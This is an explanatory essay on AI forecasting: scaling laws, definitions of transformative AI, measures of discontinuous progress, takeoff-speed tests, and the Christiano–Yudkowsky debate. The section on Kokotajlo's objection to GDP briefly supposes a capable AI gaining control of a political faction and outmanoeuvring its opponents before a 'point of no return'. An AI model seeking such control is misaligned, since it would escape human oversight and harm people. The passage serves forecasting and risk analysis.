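# Will progress toward transformative AI be continuous, and can scaling a language model alone produce an agent?

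## Language models, scaling and transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about whether it will arrive through steady advances, each close to what earlier trends predicted, or through a sudden jump. They also disagree about what will produce it. The strongest general AI systems of 2026 are built around a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Some researchers have expected such a model, once large enough, to plan and pursue goals with no other kind of training, while others have thought that an agent needs some further ingredient. The two disagreements are connected because finding a missing ingredient is one thing that could cause a sudden jump.

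### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "She filled the kettle and made a cup of", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that it comes next. It might give 0.6 to "tea", 0.2 to "coffee", and spread the remaining 0.2 over tens of thousands of others. To write, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

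Training compares the model's probabilities with text that people have written. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, so worse predictions have a higher loss. In this example, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, if the author wrote "tea", and −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, if the author wrote "coffee". A model that gave the same probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of about 10.8 on every token.

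The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training changes them gradually in the direction that lowers the average loss. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, sees no conceptual difference between this and fitting a line or a cubic curve to a handful of points. The scale is very different, since a straight line has two parameters and GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion. Developers call this stage of training pretraining, and a model that has had only pretraining is a base model.

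### Scaling laws

A developer can increase three quantities in pretraining: the number of parameters, N; the amount of data in tokens, D; and compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations the training run performs. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the token through the model and about four more to work out the adjustments, so C is roughly 6 × N × D.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss of each on text that it had not seen. The loss fell as a power of each of the three quantities, so long as the other two were not the bottleneck. For compute, with the size of the model chosen well at each budget, their fit was

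L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The exponent is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and to halve the loss a developer would need 2^20 times the compute, about a million times as much. Doubling the parameters alone, with plenty of data, multiplies the loss by 0.95. What made the result interesting to forecasters was its regularity, since the relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute and the shape of the network hardly mattered.

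Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The kettle example shows why: even a perfect predictor cannot know whether the next word is "tea" or "coffee". Later formulas therefore add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α

in which L∞ is the loss that no amount of scale removes and α says how quickly the rest shrinks. A widely used version from 2022, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, splits the removable part in two. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains its terms: the floor is the loss of an ideal model, a second term is the error that comes from having only N parameters, and a third reflects training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps.

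The same work by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla after its model, corrected the advice developers had drawn from the 2020 law. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most new compute for larger models and only a little for more data. As *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) recounts, Chinchilla showed that a developer gets the lowest loss from a given amount of compute by enlarging model and data together.

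The law's general shape has held up well, but its particular numbers are less reliable. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found an approximate power law for ordinary language models, and in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) power laws fitted the loss with an average squared error at least ten times smaller than that of the best exponential curves. The latter paper also reports that fits which leave out the floor, as some earlier ones did, badly underestimate the exponent, so the factor of a million above is specific to the 2020 fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey which found published estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when based on small models. The law is an observed regularity over the range tested so far, and there is no accepted explanation of why the loss should follow a power law at all, a gap that *What Scales in Cross-Entropy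 Scaling Law?* (2025) calls fundamental.

The scaling law predicts a language model's average loss. People buy language models for their abilities, but the formula has no term for whether a model can add, translate or run a company.

### The scaling hypothesis in 2020

After GPT-3, this regularity became the basis for a theory about intelligence. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token of internet text. Yet it could do simple arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams when given a few examples in its input. The essayist Gwern Branwen had expected the gains from size to tail off before this point, but that year he set out the theory in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It holds that intelligence comes from simple neural networks and simple learning algorithms that take in varied experience at sufficient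 scale. If so, researchers would not need to design separate mechanisms for reasoning or for learning new tasks, because larger networks would acquire these abilities as training lowered their loss.

Branwen argues that shortcuts such as memorisation stop working at scale. A small network can lower its loss on sums by memorising some of them, but internet text contains far too many sums for this to keep working. With enough data and enough parameters, a network that carries out addition predicts better than one that stores answers. The same pressure should apply to every pattern in human writing, including patterns in how people reason.

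People have since used the name "scaling hypothesis" for claims both stronger and weaker than Branwen's original. He wrote of "diverse experiences", which is broader than text. Asked whether training like GPT-3's was part of the road to general intelligence, he said it was a big part but not the whole picture. He borrowed an image from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from raw data is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. The claim that text prediction alone would produce an agent is stronger, and the essay's evidence, which came mostly from short tasks, did not establish it.

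### What developers add to a base model

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. To make the AI products that most people use in 2026, developers change this behavior with two further kinds of training.

Developers first train the model to imitate examples of the behaviour they want, such as a request followed by a helpful reply. People write or select these examples, and the developers continue training on them with the same next-token loss as before.

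The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer to a problem, often several, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In pretraining, every token has a correct answer taken from existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives one score, and nothing prescribes the tokens on the way. Training can therefore reinforce a whole course of action that works, including one that no person has written down.

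Even after training, a model only turns text into text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model. Suppose a user wants a bug fixed. The scaffold passes the request to the model along with a list of available commands. The model outputs a command to open a file, the scaffold runs it and appends the file's contents to the text, and the model outputs the next command. This repeats until the model outputs a final report or the scaffold reaches a limit. Scaffolds can also store notes between sessions or run many copies of a model side by side. The scaffold's design matters a good deal to the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 assessment of AI on software engineering, forecasts that relatively simple improvements to scaffolds will make AIs significantly more useful.

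This layering makes it harder to say what scaling has achieved. When a current system works for hours on a programming task, pretraining, imitation, reinforcement learning and the scaffold have all contributed, and we cannot tell from the finished program which of them supplied the planning.

### How large a change counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted a way to talk about AI's impact without first settling what a machine mind would be like. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The rough one is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The more detailed one covers AI that meets at least one of these descriptions:

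- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. Both allow a system to lack many human abilities, provided that the ones it has are enough to change the world. In this respect, "transformative AI" is a looser term than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

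The bar for transformative AI is nevertheless very high, and readers tend to set it too low. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars, and Muehlhauser warned that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise judges that AI's effects on business and surveillance at that time, which people called transformative, fell far short of Karnofsky's standard.

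Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, needed a more quantitative definition for her 2020 forecast, *Draft report on AI timelines*. She defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast as before if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes this definition in *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* Cotra added that if such software arrived in year Y, the world economy would more than double by year Y + 4.

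Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At ten times that rate, 30% a year, it would double every two to three years. Davidson gives Cotra's threshold as 20–30% a year. The lower figure fits her four-year doubling time, since an economy growing 20% a year is about 2.07 times as large after four years.

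Because of its assumption about use, this definition tests what the software could do, so laws or slow adoption might hold down actual growth for years after transformative AI existed. Kokotajlo accepts the definition as better than some rivals but objects to using economic growth as the measure. He argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth is a late effect of new abilities, and that humanity could lose control of events before growth picks up. His historical parallel is European expansion. European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but the growth of world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. The objection doesn't refute Karnofsky's rough definition, but it means that AI could look gradual in the economic statistics and abrupt in its abilities, or the other way round.

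### The two questions

Progress toward transformative AI is continuous if each advance along the way lies close to the earlier trend on the same measure. An advance far above that trend is a discontinuity, and its size depends on the measure and on how one draws the trend.

Continuity is separate from speed. Takeoff is the transition from AI with limited economic effect to AI that surpasses people at nearly all work. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, points out that even a fast takeoff can be continuous if the rapid progress follows a predictable pattern. Forecasters can also be badly wrong when progress is continuous. Cotra's report assumed that better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for training at a steady rate, but it underestimated that rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she assumed algorithmic progress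 of 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

The question about agency is whether making a language model larger and training it on more text would be enough to produce long-term planning and goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that steers toward an outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. These abilities might require something else, such as reinforcement learning or a method that nobody has yet invented. The answer depends heavily on what counts as scaling alone, and in particular on whether developers can add a scaffold.

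If pretraining gave a model wide knowledge of programming, law and chemistry but no ability to pursue a goal over many steps, each larger model would gain more knowledge that was of little use for long tasks. If someone then found an easy way to add that ability, the model could start using much of its knowledge at once, and its performance on real work would jump. CeSIA describes a similar mechanism called "overhang", in which hardware or data is available before the algorithms that can exploit it.

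However, finding the missing ingredient would cause a jump only if it worked well almost from the start. If it worked badly at first and improved over several years of effort and spending, forecasters could extrapolate its progress like any other trend. Even if no ingredient is missing, progress might still jump, because planning could appear abruptly once a model passed a certain size.

If progress is continuous and not too fast, weaker systems should show the dangers of stronger ones in milder form while governments and developers still have time to respond. Continuity would also make safety measures that work on weaker systems more likely to work on stronger ones. After a jump in capability, developers could be relying on tests of systems quite unlike the new one.

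## What counts as continuous progress

A discontinuity, or jump, is a departure from what people had reason to expect. A forecaster who calls an advance a discontinuity therefore needs a measure, the earlier trend on that measure, and a rule for comparing the advance with the trend. Forecasters have proposed several such rules for AI, and the same course of events can count as gradual under one and sudden under another. The terms "slow" and "fast" add to the confusion because people use them for jumps and changes in slope as well as for speed.

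### Jumps, slopes and speed

Suppose an index of AI ability has risen by 8 points a year for several years. A developer then releases a model that scores 12 points above the trend for that date. At the old rate, those 12 points would have taken a year and a half, so the model is a discontinuity of 1.5 years. If later models keep improving by 8 points a year from the new level, AI stays a year and a half ahead of the old trend.

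Now suppose that no single model stands out, but from some date the index rises by 16 points a year. This is a change of slope. After 18 months the index is 12 points above the old trend, the same as the jump in the first case, and after three years it is 24 points above. The change of slope eventually has the larger effect, even though it can't be traced to any one model. Forecasters can also extrapolate the new rate once they have noticed it.

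Continuous progress can also be fast. An index that had always risen by 50 points a year would show neither a jump nor a change of slope, but governments could still have very little time to respond.

Writers on AI have nevertheless used "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objects that policymakers will think the term means they have more time. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, while in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" and "fast" to describe only speed. In his book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months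 or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Most of what people now call slow takeoff is moderate on his scale.

### Counting years of past progress

The calculation that gave 1.5 years uses the definition in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The group measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. For example, it finds a discontinuity of a little over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007.

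AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates the size of a discontinuity by converting an advance into years of progress at the previous rate, then subtracting the years since the last record. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, the trend was 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group reports discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred years large. If a century passes with no progress and then all the expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero, because the advance only catches up with the trend.

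Measuring jumps in years makes it possible to compare bridges with chess programs, but the ten-year threshold is very demanding in a fast-moving field. To reach it, a model would have to score 80 points above trend on the index above, or about a thousand times above trend on a quantity that doubles every year. A two-year jump in AI could upset a government's plans and still fall far below the threshold, so for AI the size of a jump is more useful to know than whether it passes ten years.

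The result also depends on how one draws the trend. AI Impacts assumes a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly follow something else, and it waits for two surprising points in a row before treating them as the start of a faster trend. A change of slope can therefore register first as a small discontinuity, whose size depends on how often new models appear. If the index speeds up from 8 to 16 points a year and a new model appears once a year, the first one gains two years' worth of old progress in one year, a discontinuity of one year. With the same acceleration but a new model every three months, each model gains 4 points, or half a year's worth of old progress, and the discontinuity shrinks to three months.

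The number of discontinuities found can depend heavily on the choice of curve. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* finds eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of sailing warship and its successors from 1637 to 1876, if one expects linear or exponential growth. If one fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, there are none above ten years. For this reason, the group also has a researcher judge whether each case is a clear break from an established trend or just a point off a line that never fitted well.

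Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what is measured. For the cotton gin, AI Impacts lists several measures, including the cotton a machine can clean per minute in perfect conditions, the cotton a worker cleans in a day, and the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton. A new machine might greatly improve one of these and barely change another. Someone looking for a jump can always construct a measure that shows one. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, which jumped after her household found the cheapest shop.

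The calculation doesn't work for measures that start at zero. The number of Xootr scooters was zero until the first one was made, so that scooter represented infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes such cases. A test on which every model has scored zero has the same problem, because when a model first scores 5%, there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

One could object that this exclusion removes what people worry about, an AI that is the first of its kind and powerful from the start. AI Impacts answers that if the new ability mattered, some broader measure with a longer history would jump too. For example, an AI with a new trait that could revolutionise the economy would also raise the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving for centuries. The group concedes that it may not have examined very broad measures carefully enough. Still, its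 answer suggests that when a score first rises above zero, it is sensible to look for an older, broader measure of the same kind of work.

### Doubling times for the world economy

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output, which is about the broadest measure available. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for doubling in one. The idea is that AI strong enough to double the economy in a year should come after weaker AI has already made it grow faster than ever before.

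The same test works on other timescales, for example by requiring an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied it to estimates of world output that go back well before 10,000 BC and found two failures. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without first having doubled within a 4,000-year period. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, probably without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though the records for that period are sparse. The industrial revolution passes the test. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, and its nearest precedent is the arrival of farming.

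*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that the economy could fail this test even if the technology improved gradually. If the part of the economy that AI drives starts tiny and grows exponentially, it makes almost no difference to total output until it is nearly as large as the rest of the economy, and by then AI is close to transformative. A graph of world output would look flat and then nearly vertical, even though AI's own output grew smoothly.

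Christiano replied with some arithmetic. Assume that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. Hold human output at 1 for simplicity, and count years from the moment when AI output equals it:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | under 1% |
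| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling of total output happens as AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, total output grows by a factor of 1.98 if human output is constant. But human output would also be growing, and growth of 0.5% a year is enough to raise that factor above 2, so this world passes the test and counts as a slow takeoff.

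It passes very narrowly. If AI output quadrupled every year, the combined output of humans and AI would start its one-year doubling when AI output was only half of human output, and would have grown by about 50% in the preceding four years. Tripling is roughly the dividing line, and Christiano thought at the time of his reply that AI's economic output was growing faster than that. He put the chance of a fast takeoff by his own definition at 40–50%, up from 30% when he proposed it, with almost all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary.

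The table also supports part of the original complaint. Anyone watching economic growth in this world would see AI add 2% in year −3 and 7% in year −2, and would then have about two years before output began doubling annually. This takeoff would not feel slow, even though it meets the definition of a slow takeoff.

Christiano expected the real figures to be gentler, mainly because AI and people are partly complements: each makes the other's work more valuable, so together they produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. Economists often write this as

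Y = (A^ρ + H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is total output, A is the amount of AI work, H is the amount of human work, and ρ says how easily one replaces the other. At ρ = 1 the formula is Christiano's simple sum. At ρ = 0.5 it becomes A + H + 2√(AH), and the last term is the gain from working together. If AI work again triples every year and human work stays at 1, the first one-year doubling starts when there is 1.7 times as much AI work as human work. Over the four years before it, output has quadrupled. The boost comes earlier because even a little AI work raises output when there is plenty of human work to combine it with, and the takeoff is now clearly slow.

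When ρ is negative, the amount of human work caps output, however much AI work there is. The economy can keep doubling only once AI can do the remaining human tasks too.

People disagree about how strong the complementarity will be. One source of it would be that AI can handle short tasks while people still have to handle long ones. Christiano saw perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. Another participant thought complementarity was weak enough to ignore, but said that changing their mind on this point would make them think slow takeoff was likely. Christiano granted that full automation might have large advantages over teams of humans and AI. He also expected takeoff to look fast under some reasonable ways of valuing output and slow under others, depending mostly on how much value is assigned to AI's work on AI research.

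### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures ability more directly. Davidson asks how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person does with the brain or could do remotely, and he weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and working practices, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

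Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. The world economy was worth about $100 trillion, and roughly half of that went to workers, so at 20% AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

Davidson estimates the interval from how much more effective compute developers need to train the 100% AI than the 20% AI, and how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that developers need 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. If effective compute in the largest training run grows about threefold a year, that increase takes eight years. A fuller model, in which AI speeds up research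 and the economy as it improves, shortens this to five. When Davidson ran that model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs, the median was 2.9 years. After allowing for things the model leaves out, he gave a median estimate of three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

These estimates of speed do not show whether progress will be continuous. Davidson's model assumes that ability improves continuously with research effort, so a three-year takeoff in the model is smooth. He adjusted his personal estimate partly because the model omits some kinds of sudden progress.

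The measure is also hard to apply. Nobody keeps a complete list of cognitive tasks and how well AI does each one, new tasks keep appearing, and whether AI "can" do a task depends on how much one is willing to spend. Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks at the time. Later the same year, Astral Codex Ten described his forecast and left open the possibility that AI could already do 20% of jobs.

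### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

Davidson had considered using economic growth as the measure, for instance the time it takes growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year. He decided against it because AI's abilities might increase explosively while bottlenecks delayed their effect on the economy. Kokotajlo goes further, arguing that humanity could lose control of events, passing what he calls the "point of no return", before growth picks up. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he suggests that a single very capable AI might be enough to gain control of a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day. Speeding up the whole economy could take longer because companies would have to design products, build factories and run AI more cheaply than they can hire people.

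He gives two scenarios in which Christiano's test yields the wrong answer. In one, companies need years to deploy each new technology. Weaker AI is profitable and famous, small failures have served as warnings, and everyone can see research accelerating. But because of the delay, growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, so the test classes the takeoff as fast even though people saw it coming. In the other, a government requisitions the country's largest computing centres and scales up existing designs until it has a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, too much to change the economy, but it quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents. Growth then rises gradually, so the test classes the takeoff as slow.

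Both scenarios are coherent, and they show that the test can fail, but not that it usually would. Kokotajlo says that growth might equally well rise first. In a comment exchange on the same essay, he also conceded that the industrial revolution supports one part of the argument less than he had thought, which makes his historical evidence a little weaker.

World output can also hide the size of an advance, even without any delay. Suppose half of a fixed basket of goods becomes ten times cheaper and the other half keeps its price. The basket now costs 55% of what it did. If the first half had become ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over 50% of its original price. The second advance is a thousand times larger, but a measure of output based on that basket would be almost the same in both cases.

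In place of growth, Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slower the more it met five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- smaller failures give warning of the catastrophic kind
- the important AI systems differ from one another
- many people are alarmed about the risk
- several projects are near the front
- the world has already become strange

He accepts that this is imprecise but prefers it because these are the things people hope a slow takeoff would bring. His choice seems right for deciding how worried to be, but it is less useful for forecasting, because nobody can extrapolate a trend in how strange the world has become.

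### Smooth ability and abrupt effects

The same results can make progress look steady or explosive, depending on the scale. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of the output of 41 language models on text-based tasks. The tasks covered more than 6,000 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's classification of work. A model succeeded if the worker thought a manager would accept its output without edits. Success rates fell slowly as tasks got longer, dropping from an average of 60% by about 6.6 percentage points for tasks ten times as long, or about 2 points for tasks twice as long. A small gain in the success rate therefore lets a model match the old rate on much longer tasks. The paper reports the same improvement in two ways. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year, and the length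 of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months.

A claim about a change of slope therefore means little without a stated scale. A quantity that doubles every year has a constant slope on a logarithmic scale and an increasing one on an ordinary scale. The size of a jump measured in years depends less on the scale, because changing the scale moves the new model and the old trend line together. It changes only if the forecaster also fits a new kind of curve, as with the warships.

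The slope of success against task length also determines how sudden an improvement feels. On a much steeper curve, a model might succeed at half of one-hour tasks but only 5% of ten-hour tasks. A new model with the same success rates on tasks ten times as long would raise success on ten-hour tasks from 5% to 50%, and people who do that work would see AI go from useless to usable in one release. On the flat curve, the same tenfold extension raises success from 60% to about 66%. Mertens and colleagues call the steep case a crashing wave and the flat case a rising tide.

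Prices also produce thresholds, where a smooth fall in cost can have a sudden effect. If the cost of running an AI on some task halves every year, the drop from four times a worker's wage to twice the wage may not affect hiring, but a later drop below the wage may change the whole occupation.

A threshold on one skill can also hide progress on another. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which regulators may keep off the roads until they are safe in every circumstance. By then the cars might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, and their arrival would suddenly make cycling safer. AI Impacts doubts that this often produces large jumps, because one process replaces another all the time and large jumps are rare. New technology can also usually work alongside people before it replaces them. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* adds that when many narrow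 skills pass through the human range gradually and at different times, their combination probably won't change much faster than each one does.

Mertens and colleagues' results favour gradual effects for the work they studied, because success fell only slowly as tasks got longer, at nearly the same rate for older and newer models. But they had excluded tasks where a language model would be of little help, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that success falls much more steeply with length on software and research tasks. The same steady progress could therefore have abrupt effects on programmers' work and gradual effects on managers' work.

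## The case for smooth progress and the case against it

The best-known argument for smooth progress toward transformative AI is Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes Christiano as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson, who defended gradual progress in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI to go from weak to overwhelming with little in between. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recounts how he and Christiano met on a chat server on 14 September 2021 to work out where they disagreed. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), also contains Yudkowsky's section-by-section reply to *Takeoff speeds*.

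### Christiano's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a better one, so somebody builds it earlier.
2. Many well-funded groups compete on technologies that matter. They take the cheap improvements as soon as they can, so nobody finds a huge one lying unused near the end.
3. An AI slightly worse than one that could transform the world would already change the world a great deal.

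Together they imply that very powerful AI will have caused worldwide upheaval before anyone has incredibly powerful AI. The argument needs all three. If competition were weak, one group could skip the intermediate versions. If slightly worse AI were useless, AI could improve smoothly and its effects would still come all at once. Christiano thinks this reasoning fits most of the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

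### Near misses and thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of transformative AI come first, but he points out that they may come only an hour earlier and be of no use. His example is the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. An hour before it sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so, but nobody got a slightly smaller supply of energy from it.

A small change can determine whether a nuclear chain reaction dies out or grows. A neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the reaction grows only if, on average, more than one of those splits another atom. Over 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold if the average is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence has a threshold of this kind, partly because a capable enough AI could improve itself.

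Christiano answers that a slower form of the same process would have started earlier. If some AI could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, then an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month, and it would have become overwhelming first. Even a chain reaction has a slow form, for instance when each fission triggers an average of 1.00001 more. Whether builders see the slow form first depends on how much they change between one design and the next, so the reactor analogy doesn't settle whether AI progress will be smooth.

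Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had just released. Yudkowsky said it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a much better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful. He thinks it matters whether developers build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a very big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before. Coding has gone roughly as he described. The tools of 2021 mostly completed a few lines at a time, and people used many better versions before any could work alone for hours.

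### Crowded fields

Competition matters to the argument because it stops large gains from going unclaimed. AI Impacts illustrates this with an imaginary market for guns. Suppose guns shoot bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that shot them at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. When it arrives, bullet speed jumps but value for money hardly changes, because the new gun costs so much more. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument with little evidence behind it. Nuclear weapons fit it fairly well, since they were a huge jump in energy per kilogram but weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

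Christiano uses the same reasoning to explain AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Before AlphaGo, individual programmers had written most of the best Go programs. DeepMind used a large team and far more computing power, so the programs improved quickly. Christiano thinks the jump equaled only a few years of progress at the earlier rate, and that nobody could repeat it in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. A single AI project can still gain a lot from one good idea, but he expects the leading projects to have used the easy ideas already.

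Yudkowsky objects that inventors often succeed in a neglected part of a well-funded field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, plenty of people were spending money on transport, but few were spending it on aeroplanes. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for something people could know but few do. He says Christiano's argument assumes that AI has no important secrets left, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before others had spent $100 million on it. He thinks this is possible, but unlike most of the history of technology.

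In a later conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to how much inventors had known that others didn't. Yudkowsky summarised Christiano as believing that inventors can keep such secrets only where the industry is tiny and the invention is nearly worthless at first. Christiano agreed that the inventors had known a little more than others, but said that making something valuable generally takes many pieces of knowledge.

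A difficulty for Christiano is that a field can look crowded or empty depending on where one draws its boundary. In 1903, flight was a fairly crowded field if it included balloons and airships, but not if it included only powered aeroplanes. After any surprise, a defender of smooth progress could say that the part of the field where it happened had been empty. Christiano responds that a new approach usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. In a large field, people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes the old approach, so forecasters can see it catching up.

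The AI field has become much more crowded since this exchange. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI. But most of the industry's money goes into training and running large neural networks, such as language models. This spending makes a large unclaimed gain within these methods unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about methods that few people are trying.

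A sudden increase in spending could also cause a jump, but fast growth in AI limits how many years ahead of the trend it could put a project. Around 2020, one forecaster estimated that an American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, while the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Such an effort would have raised spending 10,000-fold, or a little over 13 doublings. The compute in the largest training runs had been doubling about every 3.4 months, so the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

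### What a slightly worse AI could do

Yudkowsky's reply mostly disputes the premise that a slightly worse AI would already change the world. He argues that a technology can contain 95% of the ideas in a later one and have far less than 10% of its effect. He points out that a year before Bitcoin, no digital currency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions, and that no company with nearly all of Amazon's ideas has a tenth of its value.

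These examples show less than Yudkowsky suggests, because they concern competition between similar products. A shop slightly worse than Amazon may lose most of its customers to Amazon, but it would have been very useful in a world without Amazon. Yudkowsky accepts that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement, but he doesn't think this will save anyone.

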